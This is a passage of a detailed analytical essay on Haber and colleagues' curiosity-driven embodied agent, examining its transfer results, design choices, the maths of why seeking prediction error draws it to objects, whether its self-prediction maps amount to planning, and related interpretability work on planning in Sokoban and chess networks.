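NeuroAILab's project page instead compares 39.7% for a curious agent trained with two objects to 12.3% for a control trained with one. That is a difference of 27.4 points, but the difference is 23.6 points when both are trained with the same number of objects. The gain is large either way, though the curious agent's features still led to the wrong shape about three times in five.

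Haber and colleagues suggest that two-object training may help because arrangements of two objects are more complex. The two-object agent also had a longer horizon and probably trained for longer, so the improvement from 28.5% to 39.7% may not come from the second object alone.

It is also unclear which network produced the curious agent's advantage in recognition. For every agent, Haber and colleagues tried features from each layer of both the world-model's and the self-model's encoders, then kept whichever did best on validation data. The frozen-encoder control and IDRW-RP both have world-model encoders with random weights, but the control scored 22.0% and IDRW-RP scored 13.0%. The additional nine points probably come from the control's self-model, which has its own encoder and was still learning. Some of the curious agent's advantage could likewise come from features that help its self-model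 forecast loss, not from a better world-model.

The results of the other two visual tests are mixed. The curious agent located objects more accurately than the random-action control, with an average error of 4.36 pixels against 5.94. The companion paper found a similar difference, 4.80 against 5.99. But the latent-prediction agent located objects no more accurately than the control. The curious agent was also no better than the control at detecting whether an object was there, though in the companion paper it was, with errors of 0.6% against 1.2%. The main paper's table therefore does not fully support its statement that agents with a self-model "substantially outperform alternatives on all three transfer tasks."

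### A smaller room and one shape per room

In the supplement to the main paper, Haber and colleagues repeated the one-object experiment in a room of 5 by 5 metres and halved the agent's maximum driving and turning speeds. The same stages appeared in the same order, about four times as fast, and the comparisons with the controls gave similar results.

This shows that the result does not depend on one exact room size. However, the smaller room was probably an easier test than the original, and a larger one would have been harder. The agent's reach remained 2 metres, so from the middle of the smaller room it could reach about half of the floor instead of an eighth. An agent moving at random would come across the object more often, so the self-model would get examples of high loss to learn from sooner.

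According to the main text, the supplement includes tests of different interaction distances, but every experiment there keeps the distance at 2 metres. Halving the room partly makes up for this by doubling the agent's reach relative to its surroundings. However, it doesn't show what would happen with a shorter reach, when the agent would need to approach objects more precisely before interacting with them.

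Unlike in the main experiment, the world-model loss in the small room fell again after the rise that came with object play. Haber and colleagues expect the same in the full-size room, but they did not have enough computing power to run that experiment for long enough. The fall matters because they describe curiosity as a cycle in which the agent masters one kind of experience and moves on to the next. The full-size one-object experiment shows this for ego-motion, but it ends before the world-model has mastered the object. If the agent in the small room was still playing as much when the loss fell, its world-model was probably beginning to master the object.

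Haber and colleagues also compared the agent's play with different shapes. They used the smaller room and slower agent, and gave each of the 16 parallel rooms its own shape for the whole of training. The agent played with most shapes about equally often, but inconsistently with some. They conclude that it had not learned to find every shape and keep it in view equally well. The overall share of play can therefore obscure poor performance on some objects. Because each shape appeared in only one room, some of the differences between shapes may be due to chance events in those rooms.

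The agent also needed some tuning. Haber and colleagues found that the exact boundary between low and high loss did not seem to matter, as long as it separated ego-motion from play. But someone who did not already know that playing with objects was the interesting behaviour would have had less guidance on where to put the boundary.

### How many times did they train each agent?

A NIPS reviewer of Haber and colleagues' paper found the evaluation "a bit squishy", partly because the number of trials for each model was unclear. The reviewer also could not tell whether the shaded areas on the charts showed a variance, twice the standard deviation or something else.

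According to the published captions, the lighter curves show the raw averages for each batch before smoothing on the training charts, and minimum and maximum values on the validation charts. Neither measures how much the result would vary if someone trained the agent again from different starting weights.

According to the paper, its figures also combine all 16 simulation instances, but these are not independent experiments, because they all train the same two networks. If those networks happened to start with helpful weights, results would improve in every room, so similar results across the 16 rooms are weak evidence that another training run would turn out the same way. The companion paper is somewhat reassuring, because its agents had slightly different scores but similar overall results. However, it comes from the same laboratory, uses nearly the same code and design, and does not report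 the spread across repeated runs either.

Later researchers have found that this sort of variation can be a problem. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (2025), which uses intrinsic motivation to control a simulated fish, describes the behaviour produced by current methods as often "fragile and inconsistent". It attributes this partly to changing surroundings and to agents having trouble telling what they can control from what they can't. Repeated runs would matter most for the two-object stage, which appeared in only one type of agent, and for the smaller gains in prediction.

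Another reviewer asked whether the agents performed well compared with other approaches or only better than versions with parts removed. The response from Haber and colleagues somewhat reassured this reviewer that the baselines were "serious". The latent-prediction agent borrows its world-model from Pathak and colleagues, so the comparison includes part of an earlier curiosity method. It does not include their learned policy, a reward for learning progress or a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. Any of these might also have led an agent to the objects, and the 2018 experiments do not show whether such an agent would have played more or less than the curious agent.

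## Why does seeking prediction error lead the agent to approach an object and keep it in view?

The curious agent approaches objects because contact with one is almost the only thing in this room that keeps producing high world-model loss. The self-model has to learn this, starting from accidental contacts. As it does, the agent increasingly chooses actions that tend to come before contact, which produces more contacts to learn from.

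### From accidental contact to habit

At first, the world-model predicts everything poorly, including the agent's own driving and turning. But ego-motion is easy to learn and occurs in nearly every frame, so the loss on it soon drops below 0.28, the self-model's threshold between low and high loss. After that, most of the steps with high loss involve an object.

Play steps are scarce. If the agent plays in 0.4% of frames, as the random-action control did, about 16 of the 4,000 steps in the 16 buffers are play steps, and only about one batch in eight includes one. However, these steps produce large prediction errors. A world-model trained almost entirely on driving learns to predict the middle class for all six force and twist numbers with near certainty. When the agent pushes something, most of those predictions are wrong. If the world-model has not yet learned to detect when an object is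 within reach, the loss on that step can exceed 4.

Each contact also appears in more of the self-model's training examples than the world-model's. Every self-model example includes the losses on the next *T* steps, so a single high loss appears in the correct answers for up to *T* moments. With *T* = 40, an average batch contains about five high losses among 1,280 answers, even while the agent is still acting at random. With *T* = 5, it contains fewer than one among 160.

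The self-model can learn from these examples which views and movements tend to precede high loss. A large blue shape in the middle of the image precedes high loss far more often than a bare wall does. When a shape is visible in the distance, driving forward precedes high loss more often than backing away does. The self-model receives both the images and the proposed action, so it can learn both patterns without labels identifying objects.

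The agent then picks actions that are forecast to produce more prediction error slightly more often. This makes it drive towards shapes a little more than it would by chance, so it makes contact more often and gives the self-model more examples of contact.

The longer forecasts rise in turn because they depend on how the agent usually behaves, and it now tends to drive up to an object after turning towards it. The small buffers help because the program soon discards records of the agent's older, clumsier behaviour.

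If this account is right, more frequent accidents should speed up the process, which fits the agent's faster progress in the smaller room.

### Why approaching an object takes foresight

In an invented example, an object is three steps away. The world-model's loss is low on each of those three steps and high on every later step, as long as the agent keeps the object in view. An agent that approaches gets *T* − 3 high-loss steps within its horizon of *T* steps (none if *T* is 3 or less), while an agent that stays away gets none.

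With *T* = 1, approaching and staying away both score zero, so the agent has no reason to approach even if its self-model is perfect. With *T* = 5, approaching scores 2, and with *T* = 40 it scores 37.

These counts assume flawless behaviour, which is unrealistic early in training. Suppose instead that the agent makes the first move towards the object, and that each of the other two moves goes the right way with probability *q*. Once the object is in play, the agent keeps it there from one step to the next with probability *s*. To keep the calculation simple, a lost object stays lost. For horizons of at least four steps, the expected number of high-loss steps is

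q² × (1 + s + s² + … + s^(T−4)).

| Behaviour in the invented case | *q* | *s* | *T* = 1 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaches, then moves as if by coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Approaches with some practice | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.6 | 13.8 |
| Approaches and never slips | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 37 |
| Stays away | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Looking 40 steps ahead is barely more useful to the beginner than looking 5 steps ahead, because it loses sight of the object almost at once. A long horizon becomes useful only after the agent has learned to keep an object in view.

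The beginner still has enough incentive to start approaching. With β = 1, a score of 0.5 makes approaching about 1.65 times as likely as staying away. This mild preference leads to more contact with objects, and practice raises the score. The agent probably learns to stay with an object first, then to approach from nearby, and only later from farther away, because each skill makes the next one more useful.

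The one-object agents in the main paper seem to have used *T* = 5, but some objects must have been more than five steps from being in play. The agent may have reached those objects partly because its self-model generalises. If the self-model gives high forecasts for a shape four steps away, it will probably also give somewhat raised forecasts when the same shape looks a little smaller from farther away.

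An agent that can keep hold of objects also needs to search less. Suppose accidental contacts last two steps on average, as they would for the beginner in the table. If they make up 0.4% of frames, they occur about 500 steps apart. An agent that also took about 500 steps to find each object, but kept it for about 780, would play in 61% of frames.

The curious agent can look ahead only through its self-model, because its world-model infers an action from the images before and after it and cannot predict where an action would lead. The agents that Keller and colleagues compared have world-models that can make such predictions, and their exploration policies learn from intrinsic rewards on imagined sequences of steps. The self-prediction maps help to answer whether a learned forecast without this kind of simulation amounts to planning.

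### What happens when the agent looks only one step ahead?

Lingelbach, Mrowca and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Curiosity-Driven Learning of Physical Dynamics*, built a related agent with a one-step horizon. The agent has no body to steer and acts by poking at points inside a box that holds one to three objects. Its self-model predicts the world-model's loss for each possible poke, and the agent chooses the poke with the highest predicted loss.

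During training, the agent pushed objects into each other, but it eventually pushed them about as rarely as chance. It scored 0.13 on a scale where random poking scores 0.12 and a policy that always aims at an object scores 1.0. Collisions between objects were also no more common than under random poking. Lingelbach and colleagues think the agent's failure to plan several steps ahead explains why its world-model did worse than one trained on data people had designed.

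This explanation fits the lack of collisions better than the lack of pushes. A collision can come several steps after the push that causes it, so a one-step forecast would miss it. But the agent can hit an object with a single poke, so a one-step self-model should have been able to forecast unusually high loss from pushing if there still was any. The world-model had probably become good enough at predicting simple pushes that the agent no longer had reason to seek them out. It did learn something from them, since in all four kinds of test scene it made smaller errors than the world-model trained on random poking.

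Lingelbach and colleagues were also developing a version that searches over sequences of actions and adds up the expected loss. They report that it favoured situations where high loss comes later, such as collisions. This supports the idea that how far ahead the agent looks matters, but they described the work as in progress and gave no figures for it.

### Why the agent turns to follow an object

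The agent keeps pushing the object it is playing with, so the object rarely stays in place and may slide out of reach or towards the edge of the image. Once the object leaves the agent's view, the forces and twists no longer add to the loss, which falls to the low level of ordinary driving.

When an object is in play but about to leave the view, the current step has a high loss whatever the agent does, because its push still takes effect. If the agent turns with the object and keeps it in play, every step within the horizon has a high loss. Otherwise, it might, for example, lose the object for ten steps before finding it again.

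| Horizon | High-loss steps if the agent follows | High-loss steps if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *T* = 5 | 5 | 1 |
| *T* = 40 | 40 | 30 |

Following the object leads to more prediction error at both longer horizons, but a one-step agent would have no reason to do it and might even have a reason to look away. If the agent turns away as it pushes, the images taken afterwards do not show what the push did, so the world-model lacks the information to predict the result and its loss is likely to be higher. The single threshold used with one object removes most of this incentive, since a visible push and a hidden one will usually both count as 1.

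Ten steps may be too low a guess for finding the object again. The self-model receives only the two most recent images. Once the object is missing from both, neither directly shows which way it went, and the agent has no memory to guide its search. Haber and colleagues expect that more complicated kinds of play will need recurrent networks, which can carry information from one step to the next.

Besides turning, the agent can keep an object within reach by choosing how it applies force. The self-model scores complete actions, so it can learn to forecast less prediction error for pushes that would send the object out of reach. The agent can apply force in any direction, so it can pull as easily as it can push. NeuroAILab describes it as using forces to gather objects in front of itself.

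### How much did the designers build in?

Several design choices make objects the main source of high loss, and some of them matter a great deal. This qualifies the claim by Haber and colleagues, in their companion paper, that the agent learned to attend to objects and interact with them "without having to have any of these concepts built in". The claim is right in that no reward is defined in terms of objects and nobody labelled their positions.

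The simplest reason is that the agent can push only objects that are in view and within 2 metres. Haber and colleagues chose this rule so that interaction would require some attention and proximity. If the agent could push an object behind its back or on the far side of the room, it would have much less reason to drive up to it or keep facing it. The rule makes looking and approaching useful, though the agent still had to discover that they were.

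Setting forces and twists to zero for objects out of reach has a larger effect. Only the companion paper describes this step, but the main experiment must have used it too. Without it, the world-model would have to guess six random numbers whenever no object was in reach, with a loss of about 0.95 for each. Averaged over eight components, the loss would be at least 0.71 even if the world-model predicted ego-motion perfectly. But according to the supplement, nearly all ego-motion losses were below the threshold of 0.28.

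Without the zeroing, the agent would probably have avoided objects, because it seeks high loss and the world-model's loss would have been higher on empty floor. When an object is present, some pushes have visible effects, which the world-model can use to work out part of the answer.

Zeroing is still sensible, since there is little point in testing a network on something that has no visible effect. But it requires information from the simulator about when an object is in play. The correct answers therefore carry some information about contact, and the world-model learns to recognise from the images when the agent's pushes will have an effect. A robot might get similar information from touch sensors, and Haber and colleagues list touch among the improvements they want to make.

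Choosing the loss threshold, which Haber and colleagues "tuned for object attention", also required telling play from ego-motion beforehand. They used agents that acted at random to check that the threshold separated play losses from ego-motion losses between the first 10,000 and 30,000 training steps.

If the threshold were far above the play losses, nearly every step would fall in the low class, and the self-model would have almost no basis for telling actions apart. If the threshold were far below the ego-motion losses, nearly every step would fall in the high class, at least until the world-model had learned to predict movement very well.

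The thresholds also favour gathering when there are two objects. By the earlier rough estimates, a world-model that has mastered only ego-motion has a loss in class 1 when one object is in reach and in class 3 when both are. A step with both objects in reach would then add three times as much to an action's score as a step with one.

These choices largely determine what the agent will seek, but the agent still has to learn how to reach it. The random-action control has the same physics and the same zeroed answers, yet it almost never plays. Starting with random weights, the curious agent had to learn from raw images which views lead to high loss and which movements lead to those views. That is a real achievement, though a smaller one than discovering unaided that objects are interesting.

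The latent-prediction agent provides a partial check. Its self-model forecasts errors in predicting the next image's code, so that loss has no force or twist components to set to zero. The agent still played in 12.8% of frames, about 32 times as often as the random-action control. Objects seem to attract an error-seeking agent even without those components, though much less strongly. The attraction may be weaker partly because a turn changes the whole image while a push often moves just one shape, which would narrow the gap between the losses from moving and from playing. The check is only partial because the agent has a tuned threshold and its encoder learns from the inverse dynamics task.

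Some later researchers explicitly designed their agents to represent objects. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) uses a world-model that represents a scene as separate objects, and its agent quickly starts interacting with them. A version with ordinary neural networks eventually performed about as well but needed more experience, so building in objects mainly made learning faster in that system.

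### Does the world-model need to keep improving?

The frozen-encoder control played in 47.9% of frames even though its world-model's visual encoder never improved. Only the layers above the encoder could learn, and the world-model remained poor at recognising even ordinary movement. On the easy test set, it identified turning 75.2% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the curious agent. This suggests that an agent can become interested in objects without an ever-improving view of the world.

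With no object in reach, even a world-model that has not learned to predict ego-motion has a loss of only about 0.24, just below the threshold, but when an object is in reach, the forces and twists raise the loss far above the threshold.

The world-model has to recognise when "middle class" is the right answer for those six numbers, but it can do so without a trained encoder. In the companion paper, Haber and colleagues fitted a linear model to the features of a world-model with random weights, and only 3.9% of its judgements about whether an object was present were wrong. Moving can therefore stay in the low class and playing in the high class however little the world-model's vision improves. The self-model has its own encoder, which trained as usual, so it could learn to recognise the situations that lead to high loss.

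A lasting gap in loss and a self-model that can learn to predict it are thus enough to make the agent seek objects. This complicates the usual description of curiosity as a cycle of mastering one thing and moving on to something harder, because the frozen-encoder control kept returning to objects while learning little about how they respond to being pushed. Bhaskara and Wang describe a similar trap with random noise.

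The gap lasted for the curious agent too. Even if it predicted ego-motion perfectly, its loss during play would fall below 0.28 only if the six force and twist components averaged a loss below about 0.37. That requires the world-model to give the correct class a probability of roughly 69% on a typical component. Its accuracy on forces and twists was still well below that at the end of training, so most play steps probably still counted as high-loss, and the agent had no reason yet to move on from the object.

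The frozen-encoder control may have played less than the curious agent because its ego-motion losses were so close to the threshold. Slightly larger errors in predicting the effects of driving or turning would push some ordinary steps into the high-loss class, making it harder for the self-model to learn that high loss goes with objects. Differences between training runs could also explain some of the gap. A control that froze the self-model's encoder instead would test the other half of the explanation, but Haber and colleagues do not report one.

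## Do the self-prediction maps show planning?

Haber and colleagues describe the curious agent's behaviour as "navigation and planning" and illustrate it with self-prediction maps. The maps show that the agent prefers movements that tend to lead to high world-model loss a few steps later. This counts as planning under some loose definitions. A stricter definition requires the agent to work out possible sequences of actions and compare where they lead, and the maps give no evidence that it does this.

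### Making a map

To make a map, Haber and colleagues give the self-model the two latest camera images and 1,000 randomly sampled actions. The self-model forecasts the loss for each action. The researchers then smooth these forecasts and plot them around the agent's position, with red for high loss and blue for low loss.

The map's two dimensions are the two components of ego-motion, driving forward or backward and turning left or right. Each point stands for a movement, not a place in the room. Red in front of the agent means that the self-model predicts high loss if the agent drives forward. The self-model never receives the agent's position, so it could not map which places in the room are interesting.

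With one object in the room, an action also has six numbers for force and twist, which the map leaves out. Haber and colleagues show pushes separately, as red arrows on the objects. Two sampled actions can therefore share a point on the map but have different forecasts because they push the object differently. If we divide the map into a 10 by 10 grid, each cell contains about ten samples, which smoothing blends into one colour. Haber and colleagues do not describe their smoothing algorithm, so large red and blue areas are more trustworthy than fine detail.

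The self-model makes a forecast for each step up to its horizon, so each future step can have its own map. Haber and colleagues show five of the 40 maps in their companion paper. Separate maps can show when the agent expects the high loss to come. If an object is a few steps away, the map for the next step should be almost the same colour everywhere, while the map for a later step should be redder on the side where the object is. The main paper does not say whether its maps show a single future step or the total over the whole horizon.

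### Twelve steps with one object

The main paper's example covers 12 consecutive time steps in a room with one object:

- At first, no object is in view, and the self-model forecasts higher loss if the agent turns around.
- When an object is in view but far away, the forecast is higher for driving towards it.
- When the object is close, the forecast is higher for turning towards it, which keeps it in view.

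On their poster, Haber and colleagues likewise say that the agent "turns around to explore for an object", then approaches it or turns to keep it in view.

At the start of the run, the images contain no sign of where the object is. The self-model must have learned that turning away from an empty view often brings an object into sight, and that high loss tends to follow. It could learn this without representing a hidden object, because every room it trained in contained an object and turning was nearly always a good way to find it.

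However, a program could behave the same way without predicting anything, by following three hand-written rules: turn if no shape is visible, drive forward if a shape looks small, and turn towards a shape if it looks large. The curious agent learned something like these rules from raw images rather than being given them, but the example cannot show whether it does anything more sophisticated than follow them.

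These 12 steps are also only one example, and Haber and colleagues do not say how they chose them from the thousands in a scene. They list navigation and planning among the behaviours they quantify, but neither the share of play nor the distance to the objects measures navigation directly. They could have recorded how much longer the agent's route to an object was than a straight line.

The published maps come from rooms with one object, where the agent never has to choose between objects. Maps from the two-object experiment might have been more informative. If the agent had a cone within reach and saw a sphere on the far side of the room, a map could show whether the self-model predicts more loss from staying with the cone or from heading for the sphere. Arrows on the cone could show whether the agent favours pushing it towards the sphere.

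### What the maps can establish

The maps display the same forecasts that the curious agent uses to choose its actions, and it is more likely to choose actions with higher forecasts. Apart from the smoothing and the missing forces, the maps therefore accurately show which movements the agent prefers. With most trained networks, it is hard to know whether a picture of the network's internal activity is related to its behaviour.

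The maps are not independent evidence of planning, because the forecasts they show are all that determines the agent's choices. If the agent heads for objects more often than it would by chance, its forecasts must favour moving towards objects. The maps would therefore be red in that direction whether the self-model had compared several routes or had only learned that driving towards a blue shape is usually followed by high loss.

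The maps show how the agent rates movements it did not make, which a video of its behaviour would not. They can also help find mistakes. If the agent drives into a corner, a map can show whether it predicted high loss there or made an unlikely random choice.

A red area shows only that the self-model predicts high loss, and the prediction may be wrong. Neither paper reports how accurate these predictions were. The program already stores the losses that followed each action, so Haber and colleagues could have checked, for example, whether high loss occurred about 70% of the time when the self-model gave it a 70% chance four steps ahead. Accurate predictions would show that the agent anticipates what its behaviour leads to, but not how it arrives at those predictions.

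### Two meanings of planning

In the stricter sense, an agent plans if it considers sequences of future actions, predicts what each would lead to, and compares the predicted outcomes to choose what to do. MuZero, a game-playing program, does this by searching through possible continuations with a learned model of the game before it moves.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. This definition does not require a separate model or search algorithm. They argue that researchers in classical AI and neuroscience understand planning in much the same way.

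In the looser sense, an agent plans if it acts on a learned estimate of long-run reward. Bush and colleagues quote a definition from neuroscience that describes planning as selecting an action or a sequence of actions according to how desirable the outcomes are. They take this to involve sequences, but its literal wording also covers an agent that learns which single action usually turns out well.

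The two kinds of agent can rate the same action very differently. Suppose that reaching an object takes five correct moves, and that an agent currently has a 0.25 probability of making each of the last four correctly. An agent that can simulate the room may find the whole sequence and rate the first move as if success were certain. An agent that relies on a learned estimate would give that move about a 0.4% chance of success (0.25⁴), because that is how often its current behavior would complete the sequence. If practice raised the probability for each remaining move to 0.9, the estimate would rise to about 66%.

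An agent with a good simulation can therefore find a route it has never taken, while one with only a learned estimate normally has to take that route or a similar one by chance before it will value the first step.

### The self-model as an action-value function

The self-model fits the looser meaning. The score σ, which the agent uses to compare actions, adds up the expected loss classes over the horizon. Because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, this can also be written as

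σ(a) ≈ E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T | last two images, a],

where *a* is the proposed action and *cᵢ* is the loss class *i* steps later. The average, E, covers everything the agent might do next under its current policy, as well as everything in the room that the two images leave uncertain. If the forecasts are accurate, the two sides are equal.

With the loss class as the reward, σ is therefore a *finite-horizon action-value function*, an action value that counts rewards over only a fixed number of steps. The self-model can learn it without predicting where the agent will be, what it will see or which actions it will take.

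Haber and colleagues consider their agent more "model-based" than those of Pathak and colleagues because it has a self-model. In reinforcement learning, a model-based agent usually uses a model of how its actions change the environment. The self-model instead predicts the world-model's loss, and the agent acts on those predictions without simulating the room. By the usual definition, it chooses actions more like a model-free agent, which learns directly how good its actions tend to be.

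The self-model makes a separate forecast for each future step, but these forecasts do not describe a sequence, so they do not amount to a plan. Suppose it gives a 0.5 probability of high loss on each of the next four steps. The agent could have an even chance of reaching an object and then playing with it for all four steps, or it could be likely to keep losing the object and finding it again. Both cases would produce the same forecasts and the same total of 2.

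The latent-prediction agent, LF-SP, has a world-model that predicts the code of the next image after an action. A program could in principle feed each predicted code back into the model to simulate several steps ahead. But LF-SP also chooses its actions through a self-model and does not run such simulations. The search over sequences of actions that Lingelbach and colleagues were developing would come closer to the stricter meaning of planning.

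The maps are also limited because the self-model has no memory. Two situations with the same two images produce the same map, even if an object has just gone out of view to the left in one and to the right in the other. The buffer of earlier experience does not help, because the program uses it for training, not for choosing actions.

The two images can still show which way the agent is turning. The self-model could learn to favour turning further in that direction, so the agent would sweep the room instead of swinging back and forth. This would look like a deliberate search, though the agent would not remember where it had already looked.

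### How researchers test for planning in other networks

The self-model could still plan internally even if it is described as an action-value function. A network may learn to look ahead because this helps it predict long-run reward. Researchers would have to examine the self-model's internal activity to find out whether it does this, as Bush and colleagues did with an agent that plays Sokoban.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so a bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Bush and colleagues studied an agent built from a recurrent network that runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. The agent learned from reward alone, without a built-in simulator or search algorithm, and after 250 million training steps it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

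They first tested whether the network represents future moves. They trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity whether the agent would later push a box off each square of the board and, if so, in which direction. Probes given a 3 by 3 patch of the middle layer had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.94 for the four directions, where 1 means no mistakes. Similar probes given the same patch of the board itself scored only 0.40 to 0.42. The network had therefore computed much of what is needed to predict where the boxes would go.

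Bush and colleagues then watched these predictions develop. In one level, the network first represented a short route for pushing a box through a corridor. That route would have blocked the corridor, and over the next rounds of computation the network switched to a longer one that worked. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate, and the agent solved more of the difficult levels. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker than their evidence that it represents future moves, because it comes largely from individual examples.

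Finally, they tried to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, then altered the network's internal activity to represent the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of a similar size in random directions.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: plan changed | Agent's route: random change | Box's route: plan changed | Box's route: random change |
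|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of the random changes varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the gap for boxes in the first layer is not very convincing. The third-layer results are much clearer and show that the agent acts on these representations, which a probe could not establish.

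The method can also produce negative results. Bush and colleagues tested whether the network stores a list of actions, such as "left, left, up", by using probes to predict which action it would take a certain number of steps later. These probes did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network seems to represent its plan as routes on the grid instead.

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plans of another network with the same type of architecture without using probes. Particular channels become active on squares where a box or the agent will later move in a certain direction. The network extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. If a route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.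 This supports the claim that the network evaluates its plans, because it shows how the network can reject a bad one.

Taufeeque and colleagues also cleared the channels' stored values to stop them carrying information from one step to the next. Clearing all 59 channels involved in routes reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Clearing a random 37 of the route channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not due only to the number of channels. They found similar channels in four other separately trained networks.

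Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave the Sokoban question to a group of AI agents without internet access. The agents received a trained network but not the findings of Bush and colleagues. On average, they rediscovered 75.8% of 11 findings. They did better at reading out future moves than at working out how the plans develop or changing them, and they missed the search from both ends. This suggests that finding information about the future is easier than showing how a network uses it. (Chung worked on both studies.)

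### Can a network without memory look ahead?

The self-model has no recurrent connections and runs only once for each proposed action. It may still be able to plan, since there is evidence that similar networks can look ahead.

Bush and colleagues ran their tests on a Sokoban agent with 24 blocks of layers and no recurrence. Its representation of where the boxes would go improved until about the tenth block. In two of the four levels they show, the network had found a complete solution by that block. They call this evidence preliminary.

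*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) gives more detailed evidence from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They switched off the program's usual search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass over the board position. On difficult puzzles that the network solved, a probe could identify the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

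Jenner and colleagues then replaced the network's internal activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. Replacing it on the square where that later move would end made the correct first move much less likely. The average effect was large enough to reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. Replacing it on most other squares had a much smaller effect. The network was therefore using information about a later move to choose its first one.

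The curious agent's self-model could have learned something similar, but looking ahead would have helped it less. In Sokoban and chess, a move that looks good can be a serious mistake, so a network benefits from checking what happens next. In an almost empty room, driving towards a visible object nearly always works, and the agent can correct a wrong turn. The self-model also encodes the images before combining them with the proposed action, so only its last few layers can work out what that action would lead to. This leaves little room for simulating several steps.

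Look-ahead found inside a network may not control what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's network found the correct move in its middle layers but then output a different one. The network still represented the later moves of the solution, and these affected its output, but its last layers favoured safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened that preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

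Probes can also detect information that may have little direct effect on what a network does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that probes could read the opponent's future moves from the network, even though changing the activity on the relevant squares had no strong direct effect on the move it chose. A convincing test of planning therefore needs both probes and interventions.

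Some researchers have used such tests on agents that move through 3D spaces, which are more like the curious agent. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) found that the networks of such agents represent which places they can reach and whether their target is visible. Switching off certain individual neurons changed the agents' behaviour dramatically. An agent could use information about where it can go to make a plan, but having that information doesn't show that it plans.

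Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing for planning in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*. They studied a real robot over 262 navigation episodes and found fairly precise plans in its recurrent memory, though only for a limited distance ahead. The robot's learned estimate of future reward was related to longer-term planning. A robot may therefore plan the next part of its route in some detail and rely on a learned estimate for the rest. The curious agent has such an estimate but no memory that could hold a plan.

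### Tests that could settle the question

The most direct behavioural test would be a detour. Researchers could put a low wall between the agent and a cone, so that the agent can see the cone but has to turn away from it to reach it. The wall would need to keep the agent more than 2 metres from the cone, or the agent could push the cone from behind the wall.

If the agent trained in many rooms with walls, it could learn from experience to turn aside when a wall is in the way. The test should therefore use new layouts, count only first attempts and allow no further training. Some layouts should include a route that looks shorter but leads to a dead end, like the blocked corridor in Sokoban. The agent would also need a horizon longer than the detour, so *T* = 40 would be better than *T* = 5.

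The 2018 agent would probably fail, because once it turned far enough for the cone to leave both images, its forecasts could no longer reflect where the cone was. It might turn back, see the cone again and drive into the wall.

Hiding an object would test memory more directly. Researchers could roll it behind a screen on the left or right, wait until the agent's latest two images contained no clue to where it went, and then record which way the agent turned first. The 2018 agent should choose the correct side only about half the time, since its self-model would receive the same information in both cases. An agent with recurrent memory could do better, but remembering where the object went would not show that the agent plans.

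Researchers could also move the object right after the agent makes its forecasts. The 2018 agent would carry out the action it had already chosen, then make new forecasts from the new images. If it still had the object in view, it should head for the new position with little delay. An agent that carried a plan from one step to the next might continue towards the old position for a while. But a good planner might also replan immediately, so a quick response would not rule out planning.

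Researchers could adapt the methods of Bush and colleagues to find out what happens inside the self-model. Haber and colleagues already fitted linear models to decode an object's current position in the image from the agent's networks. Researchers could next train probes to predict where the object will be five steps later, or which way the agent will turn three steps later. They would need to compare these with probes that receive only the object's current position and the proposed action, because in such a simple room that information may be enough to predict most of what follows.

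If the self-model did represent future positions, researchers could change that representation without changing the images, for example so that driving forward appeared to lead to a dead end. If the agent used predicted positions to compare its options, the red area on the map should then move away from driving forward, and the agent should choose another route. Haber and colleagues did not try this kind of intervention, and they left "complex planned trajectories" to future work.

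## What happens when part of the world cannot be predicted?

An agent that seeks prediction error can get stuck on something it will never learn to predict, such as television static. Researchers call this the "white-noise" or "noisy TV" problem.

### Two kinds of error

A world-model can be wrong because it has not yet learned how something works, or because the outcome is random. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for a model that makes ideal use of its experience,

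expected loss = information gain + irreducible uncertainty.

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. The *information gain* is how much the agent can expect to learn about its environment from the observation. The irreducible uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew all the rules.

Suppose an agent can pull a lever that always lights the same one of two lamps, or toss a coin that it knows to be fair. If it considers both lamps equally likely at first, its first pull and its first toss each have an expected loss of one bit. On the second try, the lever's loss is zero and the coin's is still one bit. From then on, an agent that seeks prediction error prefers the coin, although it has learned only from pulling the lever.

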